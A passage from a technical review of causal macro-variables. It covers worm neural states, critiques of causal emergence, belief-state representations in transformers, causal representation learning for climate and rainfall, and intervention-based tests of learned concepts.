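The first condition does not imply the second. In their example, an animal has four neural states. Two of them give the same probabilities of moving, feeding and resting, so they form one state, "foraging", and the other two form "recuperating". If one foraging state led to recuperating more often than the other, the groups would still account for behaviour at each moment but would no longer be closed.

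#### From recordings to states

The researchers applied the method to recordings of 107 to 131 neurons in each of five *Caenorhabditis elegans* worms. Each recording lasted 18 minutes, with nearly three measurements a second.

1. They trained 28 simple classifiers for each worm, one for every pair of eight behaviour labels, such as "forward", "slowing" and "turning towards the belly". Together, the classifiers picked the right label 92.2% of the time on average.
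2. They described each neural state by the 28 probabilities that the classifiers gave it, and clustered these lists. The clusters are the cognitive states. They repeated the clustering 100 times for each number of clusters from 2 to 20.
3. They tested whether the past and the future were independent given the present. To do this, they estimated the probabilities of the next cognitive state from the present one, and measured how much these probabilities varied with the state before that. They then simulated 1,000 sequences without any such memory. The p-value is the share of simulated sequences that varied more than the real one.
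4. For each worm and number of clusters, they kept the clustering with the highest p-value.

The researchers found no significant evidence of memory with 3 to 19 states. The average p-value was highest with seven states. They don't consider any of these numbers the correct one, because each describes the worm in a different amount of detail.

#### Two kinds of slowing

The behaviour labels alone were not closed. In the third worm, the test rejected independence (p = 0.015). Slowing led to one type of reversal more often after a turn towards the belly and to another type more often after a turn towards the back, so predicting the reversal would require knowing what came before the slowing.

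With three cognitive states, the method split the third worm's slowing into two kinds, one that was part of a *pirouette* (a series of reversals and turns) and one that was part of a long run forward. Biologists already knew both patterns, but the method used no information about them. It found both in all five worms, although it needed four cognitive states for two of the worms.

The states also differed in what the worm was likely to do next. During a long reversal, the third worm began a turn towards the belly at 3.04% of time steps in one cognitive state but 0.17% in another. Turns towards the back were about equally common in both. By comparing the average neural activity in such states, the researchers predicted which neurons an experimenter would have to stimulate or suppress to make a turn more likely. In an AI system, the same approach might split outputs that people had labelled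 "deceptive" into two kinds, if different behaviour tends to follow each.

#### How strong is the evidence?

The worms could not move during the recordings, so other researchers had inferred the behaviour labels from the activity of certain neurons, using what they knew about those neurons in moving worms. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues left eight of these neurons out of the classifiers, but other neurons are active along with them, so the 92.2% accuracy partly measures how well some neurons predict others. The accuracy is probably also inflated because the classifiers were tested on randomly chosen moments, which were often a fraction of a second from moments in the training data.

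Nobody stimulated any neurons, so the method's groups are behaviourally consistent only for observed activity. The researchers accept this and cite the coarsening theorem to argue that a few experiments could show which groups to merge.

They also acknowledge that failing to reject independence does not prove it. The p-values are weaker evidence than they look. With 19 states, the test has to estimate 19³ = 6,859 probabilities from about 3,000 measurements, so it could easily miss real memory. It also checks only one extra measurement back, about a third of a second.

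Choosing the highest of 100 p-values makes a pass even more likely. Suppose a clustering is not closed and the test would detect this 95% of the time. In 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. The actual attempts were not independent because they used the same data, but the selection still favours passing. The researchers reply, correctly, that holding back some data for a final test would have made memory even harder to detect, but that is a reason to collect longer recordings.

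Even a perfect test for memory would not establish dynamic consistency. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues treat a memoryless sequence of cognitive states as sufficient, but the chain that picks a₁ or a₂ afresh at every step is a counterexample. Its coarse sequence has no memory, yet setting a₁ and setting a₂ have different effects. A better check, possible with the same recordings, is whether the full neural state predicts the next cognitive state better than the present cognitive state does.

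Brennan and Proekt used the same recordings. Their macro-variables are the loop that the brain activity is following and its position on that loop. They worked these out from four worms and used them to predict the behaviour of the fifth. The position on the loop also predicted when a spell of backward movement would end, much better than the time since it began did. These predictions could have failed, so their success is stronger evidence of closed dynamics than a high p-value.

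### Do coarse levels have more causal power?

Some researchers make a bolder claim, that a coarse description can capture more causation than the complete fine-grained one. Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) calls this *causal emergence*. It relies on a measure called *effective information*. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and records the next state. The effective information is

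EI = H(next state) − average of H(next state | do(x)).

H is the entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit and a choice among four equally likely options has two. EI is high if the system's states have predictable and different effects.

For example, suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, and from the fourth it stays there. Merging the first three gives a coarse system with two states, each of which always leads to itself.

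| Description | How often the experimenter sets each state | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| Four fine-grained states | 1/4 each | 0.81 bits |
| Two coarse states | 1/2 each | 1 bit |
| Four fine-grained states | 1/6 for each of the first three, 1/2 for the fourth | 1 bit |

The first two rows are a case of causal emergence, because the coarse description has more effective information than the fine one. But the experimenter also intervened differently in the two rows. Setting the two coarse states equally often means setting the fourth fine state half the time instead of a quarter of the time. In the last row, the same interventions give one bit at the fine level too, so the whole gain comes from changing how often the experimenter sets each state.

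In general, if both levels use the same mixture of interventions, the coarse description can never have more information than the fine one, because computing a coarse value from a fine one cannot add any. Hoel links causal emergence to *channel capacity*, the most information a noisy channel can carry when the sender chooses the best frequency for each signal. That link is sound, but a sender at the fine level can also choose the best frequencies.

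Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, trace the problems to Hoel's averaging and to the equal weighting of states, which is not a property of the system. They object that the resulting macro-variables can be ambiguous, as total cholesterol is. If the system leaves group A with probability 0.3 from state a₁ and 0.1 from state a₂, averaging gives the group a probability of 0.2, which is wrong for both states.

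They also show that grouping the states and skipping intermediate steps can give different answers depending on which is done first, although the order should not matter. Suppose the system never switches between a₁ and a₂, and never returns to A after leaving. Grouping first gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of still being in A after two steps. Calculating the two-step probability for each fine-grained state and then averaging gives (0.49 + 0.81)/2 = 0.65. After ten steps, the two answers are 11% and 19%.

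*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) defended the idea by comparing many other measures of causation. When the fine level was noisy, it found causal emergence in all of them except effective information weighted by how often the states naturally occur. This exception supports the critics, because with that weighting both levels describe the same mixture of states. Coarse descriptions are often shorter and more robust to noise, but effective information doesn't show that they have causal power missing from the fine level.

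#### A "conscious variable" in mice

Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Emergence of Consciousness through Learned Multiscale Neural Dynamics in Mice*, applied effective information to recordings from the cortex of five mice. The mice were awake for 100 seconds, breathed an anaesthetic for 600 and recovered for 800. The researchers averaged the neurons into 32 clusters. They trained a neural network to compress these into 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 variable, and to predict the next moment at each level while maximizing effective information.

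Effective information was highest for the single variable, which the paper calls the "conscious variable". Its advantage over the 32 clusters was greatest when the mice were awake and smallest when they were under either of two anaesthetics. Shuffling the recordings in time lowered the single variable's effective information, and simulated random drift gave even less.

The result shows that brain activity has different dynamics under anaesthesia, but the variable's name goes well beyond the evidence. The awake mice could move on a treadmill, so the variable might reflect movement or general alertness. Wang and colleagues intervened only inside the learned model. They also required only that its prediction error be smaller than the variance of the data, a low standard that always predicting the average would nearly meet. For slowly changing signals, a fairer comparison would be a model that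 predicts no change.

#### Information that no single part has

Another definition of emergence avoids the problem of weighting. McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data*, call a macro-variable V emergent if

I(V(t); V(t+1)) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ(t); V(t+1)) > 0,

where I is the information that one quantity gives about another. The macro-variable has to predict its own future better than the individual parts do when their separate contributions are added up. It doesn't have to beat all the parts considered together, so this is a more modest claim.

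They tested the method on strings of random bits in which two variables each stayed the same from one step to the next 99% of the time. One was the parity of the first group of bits (whether it contained an odd or even number of 1s), and the other was the value of one extra bit. No single bit reveals the parity. A network trained to maximise the difference above found the parity, while a network trained only to predict found the extra bit. Both variables predict their own future equally well, so closed dynamics alone does not determine which variable a method will find.

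### Belief states in transformers

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, builds closed variables directly. It groups two histories together if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. If the same event then follows both, the extended histories also give the same probabilities, so they still belong together. Researchers in reinforcement learning arrived at the same idea independently, as *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recounts.

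The theory makes a testable prediction about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Suppose a hidden process with a few states produces the text. A perfect predictor needs a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. If η is the present belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of producing the token x while moving between hidden states, the next belief is

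η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. The next belief depends only on the present belief and the new token.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. After seeing only "01", a predictor knows that the random digit comes next. After seeing only "10", it cannot tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. Both histories give even odds for the next digit, but if that digit is 0, the following digit must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The next-digit odds are therefore not a closed variable, because the current odds and the next digit don't determine the new odds, whereas the belief state, the predictor's probabilities for each position in the cycle, can be updated from its current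 value and the next digit.

#### Finding beliefs in activations

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on text from a process with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about which state the process is in form a fractal inside a triangle. They used linear regression to find a plane in the network's 64-dimensional activations that reproduced the fractal. The fractal appeared gradually during training and held up on data they had left out of the regression. When they shuffled which belief went with which activations, it collapsed to a point.

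For a second process, many different beliefs give the same odds for the next token. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-token odds (R² = 0.31). Training the network only to predict the next token had therefore led it to keep information about later tokens too.

Large language models seem to do something similar with processes that are new to them. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. Probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Some of this accuracy has a simpler source, because for most of the processes the researchers examined closely, probes could recover beliefs based on recent letters surprisingly well even when every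 letter in the sequence was random. Scores on the real sequences were usually higher, by amounts that roughly matched the theory.

#### A perfect probe with no effect

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) changed the activations of Shai and colleagues' small transformer along directions that probes had found. They compared the directions from an ordinary regression probe with those from a *ridge* probe, which adds a penalty for large weights, and with directions trained on the results of interventions.

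| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after changing the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe read the beliefs best, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. To see why, consider one principal component of the activations. The probe gives it the weight

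w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, a component that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance. In this network, a single component with almost no variance held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. The penalty removes most of that weight. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by testing interventions, so the success of the ridge probe doesn't show that any penalty would do.

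*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes an even clearer failure in the language model OLMo-2-1B. A probe decoded the beliefs well, but replacing all the activations at the chosen point did not change the predictions as expected.

#### Are the beliefs closed?

Balcells and colleagues also changed the beliefs in their models. They used a regression from beliefs to activations (the reverse of a probe), which avoids the huge weights. When they replaced the belief at the last ten positions, the model's next-token odds moved towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

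However, changes in roughly the first third of the layers often failed because later layers restored the original prediction. Information outside the belief directions must therefore have influenced the later layers, so the beliefs at the early layers were not closed. This may be partly because the exact rule updates one belief after each token, while a transformer's attention uses information from all earlier positions directly. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) finds that attention changes the ideal pattern of beliefs.

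Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the changed beliefs affect anything beyond the next token. Checking this is the most important test for closed dynamics. In the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit, swapping the belief after "01" for the one after "10" should change the odds for later digits but not for the next one. To see this, an experimenter would have to make the swap and then let the model continue for several tokens.

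All these tests use artificial processes whose hidden states the researchers know. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that success on such data doesn't show that models track beliefs in ordinary language, and proposes hiding a known variable in realistic text. For deception, nobody can calculate what the correct belief would be, but researchers can still make the two comparisons from the four-state chain. They could use a probe to label each sentence of a model's output and predict the next label from the current one. They would then add the earlier labels to the prediction, and after that the full activations, including those at earlier positions. If the probe labels both a villain's dialogue and a concealed mistake "deceptive", and the two tend to continue differently, adding the activations should improve the prediction.

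## Learning the variables and their causal links together

Climate scientists often want to know which of several coarse variables, such as one for each ocean and one for rainfall, affect the others. They have usually first reduced the measurements to a few numbers and then looked for causal links between them. *Causal representation learning* combines the two steps, so that the search for links can influence the choice of variables.

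### Reducing first, looking for causes second

In *Identifying causal gateways and mediators in complex spatio-temporal systems*, Runge, Petoukhov and colleagues (2015) applied the two-step method to weekly air pressure from 1948 to 2012 at 10,512 points around the world. They reduced the points to 60 rotated principal components. A *causal discovery* algorithm then linked two components if one predicted the later value of the other, and removed the link if other components could explain it.

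In the resulting network, raising the pressure over the eastern Pacific by one standard deviation lowers the pressure over the Arabian Sea three weeks later by 0.08 standard deviations. More than 60% of this effect passes through the region around Indonesia. Runge and colleagues acknowledge that a common cause missing from the 60 components could still produce false links.

Such networks do contain information about the climate. Nowack, Runge and colleagues built them from the output of 20 climate models in *Causal networks for climate model evaluation and constrained projections* (2020). Networks from separate runs of the same model were more alike than networks from different models. Models whose networks were closer to the network from reanalysis data also tended to simulate rainfall over land more accurately (a correlation of 0.7).

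The method's reduction step ignores the causal links, so it can discard a component that matters, as in the earlier warming example. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) describes two fields whose only causal link is between their second principal components.

A poor summary can also create a false link. Suppose the Pacific affects East African rain only by warming the Indian Ocean. Let the Indian Ocean's temperature I equal the Pacific's temperature P plus some independent variation, and let rainfall equal I. The researcher's index J equals I plus an error, because it averages over a box that doesn't quite match the waters that matter. If P, the independent variation and the error all have the same variance, the best linear prediction of rainfall is

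0.5P + 0.5J.

The Pacific seems to have a direct effect on rainfall, although it has none.

Ninad and colleagues suggest running the statistical tests on whole fields. When that needs too much data, they adjust the reduction until its results agree better with those from the full fields. Causal representation learning instead learns the reduction and the links together, so a pattern with little variance can be kept if it helps to predict something else.

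### Different hidden variables, same data

Learning everything at once creates a new difficulty, which the two sources of warming from earlier can illustrate. In that example, the temperatures were

west = 2A + B, east = A + 2B.

Now define two other variables, U = (A + B)/√2 and V = (A − B)/√2. The same temperatures are then

west = 2.12U + 0.71V, east = 2.12U − 0.71V.

If A and B are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, so are U and V. Both descriptions then imply the same probability distribution over pairs of temperatures, so no amount of temperature data can distinguish them. Rotating by other angles gives infinitely many more equivalent descriptions.

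The choice of description changes the causal claims. If rainfall depends only on A, it has one cause in the first description but two in the second, where it equals 0.71U + 0.71V. A model is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one description, apart from harmless changes such as swapping the variables' names or changing their units. Neural networks make identifiability harder to achieve because they can bend and stretch the hidden variables as well as rotate them.

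### Assumptions that leave one answer

Researchers can rule out the unwanted descriptions by assuming more about the system.

| Assumption | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes come before effects | Gives each link a direction | Fails if effects occur faster than the measurements |
| Few links between hidden variables | Rules out mixtures that need extra links | Fails if the real links are dense |
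| One hidden variable per measurement | Rules out mixtures that make a measurement depend on two variables | Cannot describe overlapping influences |
| Known interventions | Changing A alone reveals A's pattern | Someone must be able to change A alone |
| A causal graph fixed in advance | Gives each variable a known role | A wrong graph can give wrong effects without fitting worse |

Time order and sparse links work well together. Suppose A keeps 90% of its value from one week to the next and B keeps 30%, and independent random kicks of equal size drive both. Each variable then depends only on its own past, which makes two links. For the rotated variables, the same system is

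U(t+1) = 0.6U(t) + 0.3V(t) + kick, V(t+1) = 0.3U(t) + 0.6V(t) + kick.

This takes four links, so a preference for fewer links favors A and B. But if A and B both kept 60%, U and V would also need only two links, and this preference could no longer distinguish the two pairs.

The assumption that each measurement depends on only one hidden variable is false in this example, because both sources warm both places. It would hold if A warmed only the west and B only the east. The assumption would then rule out every rotation except a swap, because any other rotation would make at least one place depend on two variables.

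### From pressure maps to a climate emulator

*Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called CDSD, which assumes that each grid point depends on only one hidden variable. CDSD connects grid points to hidden variables through a table of weights, with one row per grid point and one column per variable. The weights cannot be negative, and the columns must be at right angles, which means that multiplying any two columns entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. Since no product can be negative, every product must be zero, so no grid point can have a positive weight for two variables.

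They prove that this makes the hidden variables identifiable, up to relabelling and rescaling each one separately. If the variables affect one another only after a delay, the causal graph is identifiable too.

In simulations where the hidden variables affected the measurements linearly, CDSD and the two-step method both recovered those variables almost perfectly (correlations of at least 0.95). When the links between the variables were also linear, the two-step method usually found them slightly more accurately, so joint learning is not always an improvement. But the two-step method failed when the effects on the measurements were nonlinear, while CDSD did much better. The simulations satisfied CDSD's assumptions, and CDSD was given the true number of hidden variables. Methods of this kind have failed on a physical test device.

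Brouillard and colleagues then gave CDSD 75 years of weekly air pressure data from 6,250 grid cells and set it to learn 50 variables. It divided the world into connected regions, although the method doesn't require neighbouring cells to be grouped together. Three of the regions were the eastern, central and western tropical Pacific, which El Niño links. Without the constraints on the weights, the regions were scattered and harder to recognise.

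#### Running the learned model forward

Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering*, developed CDSD into PICABU, an emulator that imitates a climate model using much less computation. They first tested it on SAVAR, a simplified climate simulator with known causal links. *Causality for Earth Science* (2024), a review of causal methods, credits SAVAR to Tibau and colleagues, who also developed Mapped-PCMCI, a version of the two-step method. PICABU recovered SAVAR's links slightly better than CDSD and better than the two-step method, though all three were given the true number of variables and links.

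PICABU was then trained on 800 years of monthly temperatures from a simulated climate without human influence. CDSD's predictions diverged on these data. To prevent this, PICABU's training also rewards realistic variation at each scale in space and time. As it runs, PICABU draws several possible next months and favours those with a realistic spatial pattern. Removing either this filter or the limit on the number of links made PICABU diverge too.

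| Standard deviation | Climate model | PICABU | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niño 3.4 index | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Global mean temperature | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Hickman and colleagues conclude that PICABU comes closest to the climate model overall. It does come closest on El Niño's variability, but it overestimates the variability of global temperature by about as much as the two-step method underestimates it.

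PICABU also lets researchers intervene on a hidden variable. When they raised the variable for the eastern equatorial Pacific during a simulated warm spell, the emulator predicted an even warmer world the next month. This shows what the emulator has learned, but checking whether it is right would require making a similar change in the original climate model.

*Learning Hierarchical Causal Representations of the Effects of Forcings on Temperature* (2026) extends this approach to include pollution. In its model, greenhouse gases act through a single global variable, while soot and sulphur dioxide act on regional ones. The trained model correctly predicts that soot warms East Asia and sulphur dioxide cools it, but it overestimates global warming in a scenario it had not seen. The assumptions do not guarantee that the model can separate the effects of carbon dioxide and methane, because both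 act through the same global variable.

The rule of one hidden variable per place also leaves out direct effects between places, such as heat flowing from one region to the next. In *Learning General Causal Structures with Hidden Dynamic Process for Climate Analysis*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) allow for these effects and for noisy measurements. They prove that three consecutive observations can identify the hidden state as a whole if those observations vary enough with it. The individual variables could still be mixed together, and separating them requires the causal links to be sparse.

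The true causal graph is unknown for real climate data, so none of these results can be checked against it. *Discovering Latent Causal Graphs from Spatiotemporal Data* (2024), for example, evaluates its regions and links by whether they resemble known climate patterns, which favours methods that find what experts already expect.

### The Pacific, the Indian Ocean and East African rain

Spuler and colleagues fix the causal graph in advance. They wanted to separate the Pacific's direct influence on East African rainfall from its influence through the Indian Ocean. The graph's three arrows run from the Pacific to the Indian Ocean, from the Pacific to rainfall, and from the Indian Ocean to rainfall. They call the method DAG-VAE, after *directed acyclic graph* (a causal diagram without loops) and *variational autoencoder*.

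A variational autoencoder compresses each map into a probability distribution over a few numbers and then rebuilds the map from them. Spuler and colleagues used one number for each ocean and two for rainfall. If x is a map and z its compressed version, training minimises

reconstruction errors + D(q(z_pac | x_pac) ‖ p(z_pac)) + D(q(z_ind | x_ind) ‖ p(z_ind | z_pac)) + D(q(z_rain | x_rain) ‖ p(z_rain | z_pac, z_ind)).

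Each D measures the difference between q, the distribution that the encoder computes from the map, and p, the distribution that the causal graph predicts. The last term is small only if the two ocean numbers predict the compressed rainfall well, so it favors keeping the ocean patterns that matter for rain, even if they account for little of the variation in temperature. A further penalty keeps the links sparse. The links are linear, and they have no time lag because the atmosphere responds to the oceans in less than a month.

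#### How well it predicts rain

Spuler and colleagues first trained DAG-VAE on *hindcasts*, forecasts that a seasonal forecasting model makes for past years. Hindcasts provide many more examples than the observed record. The team then continued training on reanalysis data from 1981 to 2023, leaving out the first ten years for testing. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal rainfall.

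| Method | Hindcasts, all | Hindcasts, test data | Reanalysis, all | Reanalysis, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-VAE | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Principal components | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Ocean indices, rain at each point | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Ocean indices, average rain | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Spuler and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning the variables and links together. But some of it may come from DAG-VAE's ability to represent nonlinear relationships, such as the different shapes of El Niño and La Niña, which principal components cannot represent. Training a separate nonlinear autoencoder for each field and linking them afterwards would show how much the joint training contributes. Every method did poorly on the reanalysis test data, though DAG-VAE did best.

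#### The missing dipole

To estimate the Pacific's direct effect, the researchers held the Indian Ocean's number at normal and varied the Pacific's. With the hindcasts, El Niño brought more rain off the coast and less inland. MacLeod and colleagues had found the same two-sided pattern, or *dipole*, in experiments with a slightly older version of the same forecasting model. DAG-VAE's most impressive result is that it recovered the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody had intervened.

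The dipole did not appear in the reanalysis data, where La Niña dried the whole region and El Niño brought slightly more rain inland over Kenya, Uganda and northern Tanzania. The result persisted when the researchers chose different training years or extended the data back to 1940. They suggest that the forecasting model may be biased or that the reanalysis may contain too few years, and they note that the reanalysis rainfall also has errors.

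The direct effect of La Niña could also be an artifact of a poor summary of the Indian Ocean. It looked like a weaker version of the Indian Ocean's own effect, which would be expected if a single number left out part of the Indian Ocean's state and the model attributed the effect of the missing part to the Pacific, as in the example with the index J. But versions of DAG-VAE with four to ten numbers per field gave similar patterns, which counts against this explanation.

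The data could not have shown that the assumed graph was wrong, because the graph links every pair of variables. Its links are linear and have no time lag, so with Gaussian noise, reversing the arrow between the oceans would fit the data equally well. The direction of that arrow rests on what climate scientists know about the oceans. If the two ocean variables have a correlation of 0.6 and the Pacific drives the Indian Ocean, raising the Pacific variable by one standard deviation raises the Indian Ocean variable by 0.6 standard deviations. If the Indian Ocean drives the Pacific, raising the Pacific variable has no effect on the Indian Ocean. Reversing the arrow would therefore change the Pacific's estimated total effect on rain, but not the estimated direct effects of either ocean.

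### What agreement across runs proves

Spuler and colleagues trained DAG-VAE on the hindcasts 25 times, each time from different random starting weights. The average correlation between runs was 0.97 for the Pacific number, 0.90 for the Indian Ocean number, and 0.93 and 0.90 for the two rainfall numbers. They take this as a sign that the model is identifiable in practice.

High agreement between runs shows that the result isn't an accident of the starting weights. Sparse autoencoders often fail this test. But the variables may still not be the true ones, because a method can produce the same result every time by always making the same arbitrary choice. In the two-source example, principal component analysis always returns the same equal mixtures of A and B.

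The agreement between runs for the oceans is also less informative than it looks, because a single number has no other number to mix with. The two rainfall numbers could have been rotated into different mixtures in each run, so their agreement is better evidence. On the reanalysis data, agreement ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, but those runs started from weights already trained on the hindcasts, which probably made them more alike.

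Brouillard and colleagues report a score with the same name, the *mean correlation coefficient*. In their simulations, it compares the learned variables with the true ones, which is a far stronger test.

### Identifiable concepts in language models

Activations meet some of the assumptions better than climate data do. The order of causes is known, because each layer receives input only from earlier layers and each token can affect only later tokens. Researchers can also set any activation, although they don't know in advance which combination changes just one concept. Sparse links seem plausible, since most concepts have little to do with one another. But the assumption that each measurement reflects only one hidden variable fails, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. There is also no reliable causal graph for deception that researchers could fix in advance.

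#### Learning from differences

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi et al., 2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. For example, two descriptions of spectacles might differ in colour and material but not in shape. The autoencoder represents the difference between the two texts' activations using as few concept changes as possible. The pairs are a weak form of known intervention, since the researchers know that something changed but not what.

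They prove that the method recovers the changing concepts, up to order and scale, under several assumptions. Each activation must be a weighted sum of the concepts, and there can't be more changing concepts than activations. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together change all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, which rules out concepts that are either on or off.

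The table shows how closely the directions learned in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, matched human labels. A score of 1 is a perfect match. GemmaScope is a set of standard sparse autoencoders for the same model.

| Concepts | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts in word pairs | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
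| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The new method has a large advantage on simple word pairs designed to test it, but almost none on refusal. A probe trained on labels did much better on both sycophancy and refusal, so researchers who have labels should use them. The proof may still help with concepts that nobody has thought to label, but its assumptions are much harder to check in realistic text.

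Across methods, directions that matched the labels more closely usually also gave better control of the model, changing its activations more accurately. But when Joshi and colleagues gave their autoencoder more dimensions than there were changing concepts, the match with the labels fell substantially while the changes became more accurate.

#### Links between concepts

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also learns links between concepts, both within a token and from earlier tokens to later ones. Earlier methods of this kind ran out of memory at a few hundred variables or fewer. This one keeps all the links linear, which let it handle 1,024 variables on artificial data, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the learned and true variables. The method assumes that the noise does not follow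 a bell curve, to avoid the rotation problem.

They then trained the method on one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, using 50 million tokens of text. One link it found ran from a feature for "appeals" to a feature for "affirmed", as in legal reports where a higher court confirms a decision. The strength of the top link in legal text was about 20 times the standard deviation of all the links, compared with 0.5 times for a regression on ordinary sparse autoencoder features. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because its sparsity penalty pushes most other links towards zero, which shrinks the standard deviation.

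The proof doesn't cover most of these examples. It requires that the activations determine the concepts, which is impossible when a linear model has 3,072 concepts and only 768 activations. Song and colleagues also trained a version with 768 concepts that fits the theory, but most of their published examples come from the 3,072-concept version.

These links between tokens also have a more basic problem, which is that they cannot be direct causes inside the network. In a transformer, a layer's activations at one token can influence later tokens only through higher layers or through the words the model then generates. Here the model was processing text that people had already written, so changing the "appeals" feature would not change the "affirmed" feature in the same layer. The link describes a regularity in legal writing that the activations reflect. To test whether the model uses this regularity,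 researchers would have to change the "appeals" feature and see whether the model then gives "affirmed" a higher probability as a later word.

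## Testing a candidate variable by intervention

A single intervention on the "appeals" feature sets its value in only one of many possible ways, so it would not show that the feature is a causal macro-variable. Similarly, a trial of one cholesterol drug tests only one way of raising total cholesterol.

Interventions support a macro-variable if the experimenter sets the same coarse value through several fine-grained states and gets about the same effect each time. The system should also be able to reach those states by itself, because in a state that wouldn't otherwise occur, it may respond through mechanisms it doesn't normally use.

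### Replacing the sea's temperature in a model

Climate scientists can't warm the real Pacific, so they use simulations to test the effects of warming it. MacLeod, Graham and colleagues (2020), in *Causal pathways linking different flavours of ENSO with the Greater Horn*, describe the experiments on East African rain whose results DAG-VAE partly reproduced. They used a model of only the atmosphere, with sea temperature as an input. In 37 control runs, the sea had its normal temperature for the time of year. Each run started from the weather of 1 September in a different year, and averaging the runs removed most of the chance variation. The researchers then changed the temperature of part of the ocean and ran the model again.

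| Change to the sea temperature | Effect on East African rain, October–December |
|---|---|
| Eastern Pacific 1 °C warmer throughout | Wetter |
| Pacific warming from five ordinary El Niños | Wetter near and off the coast, drier inland |
| Pacific warming from five El Niños centred further west | No significant change |
| Indian Ocean pattern from the five ordinary El Niños | Wetter across the region |
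| Both oceans' patterns from the five ordinary El Niños | Wetter across the region |

With the Indian Ocean held at normal, "a warm Pacific" is an ambiguous cause of East African rain, because its effect depends on which part of the Pacific is warm. The patterns also differed in strength, so a stricter test would first scale them to the same Niño 3.4 value. MacLeod and colleagues think weaker warming explains the weaker effect of the El Niños centred further west. But strength alone is unlikely to explain why one pattern dried the interior and another didn't.

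The simulation also added only the warm parts of each El Niño pattern. An El Niño centred further west typically has cooler water on both sides, so this left out part of what defines it.

The Indian Ocean's pattern produced widespread rain with or without the Pacific's, so the researchers consider the route through the Indian Ocean the main one. Two real seasons support this. In October and November 2011, the Indian Ocean was in its rain-bringing state, and rain was heavy despite a La Niña. The 2019 season was one of the wettest on record, with a record-breaking Indian Ocean Dipole and no El Niño.

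#### The right temperature with the wrong heat

The model's errors limit these conclusions. Its winds matched observations best when only the Indian Ocean changed and less well when the Pacific changed too, so the model may exaggerate the Pacific's direct influence.

Another problem with fixing the sea temperature is that the water can then heat the air above it indefinitely, whereas real water cools as it gives up heat. In *Challenges with interpreting the impact of Atlantic Multidecadal Variability using SST-restoring experiments*, O'Reilly, Patterson and colleagues (2023) studied a gentler method, which lets a simulated ocean interact with the air while continually nudging its temperature towards a target. They compared nudged simulations of slow warming in the North Atlantic with observations and with simulations without nudging.

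In the observations and the free simulations, slightly less heat than usual left the subtropical Atlantic in warm decades. When researchers nudged this water to be warm, more heat left it. For the same warming, the nudged simulations produced about twice as much extra rain over the tropical Atlantic as the free ones. The Pacific trade winds also strengthened in the nudged simulations, while the air circulation that includes those winds tended to weaken in the free ones. Nudging only the waters further north did not cause these problems.

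All these simulations had realistic maps of Atlantic temperature but unnatural flows of heat, which a temperature map doesn't include. The finding concerns changes over decades in a different ocean, so it doesn't refute the East African experiments. But those experiments also fixed the sea temperature, and comparing their heat flows with those of real El Niños would be a sensible check.

### Lesions, stimulation and activity

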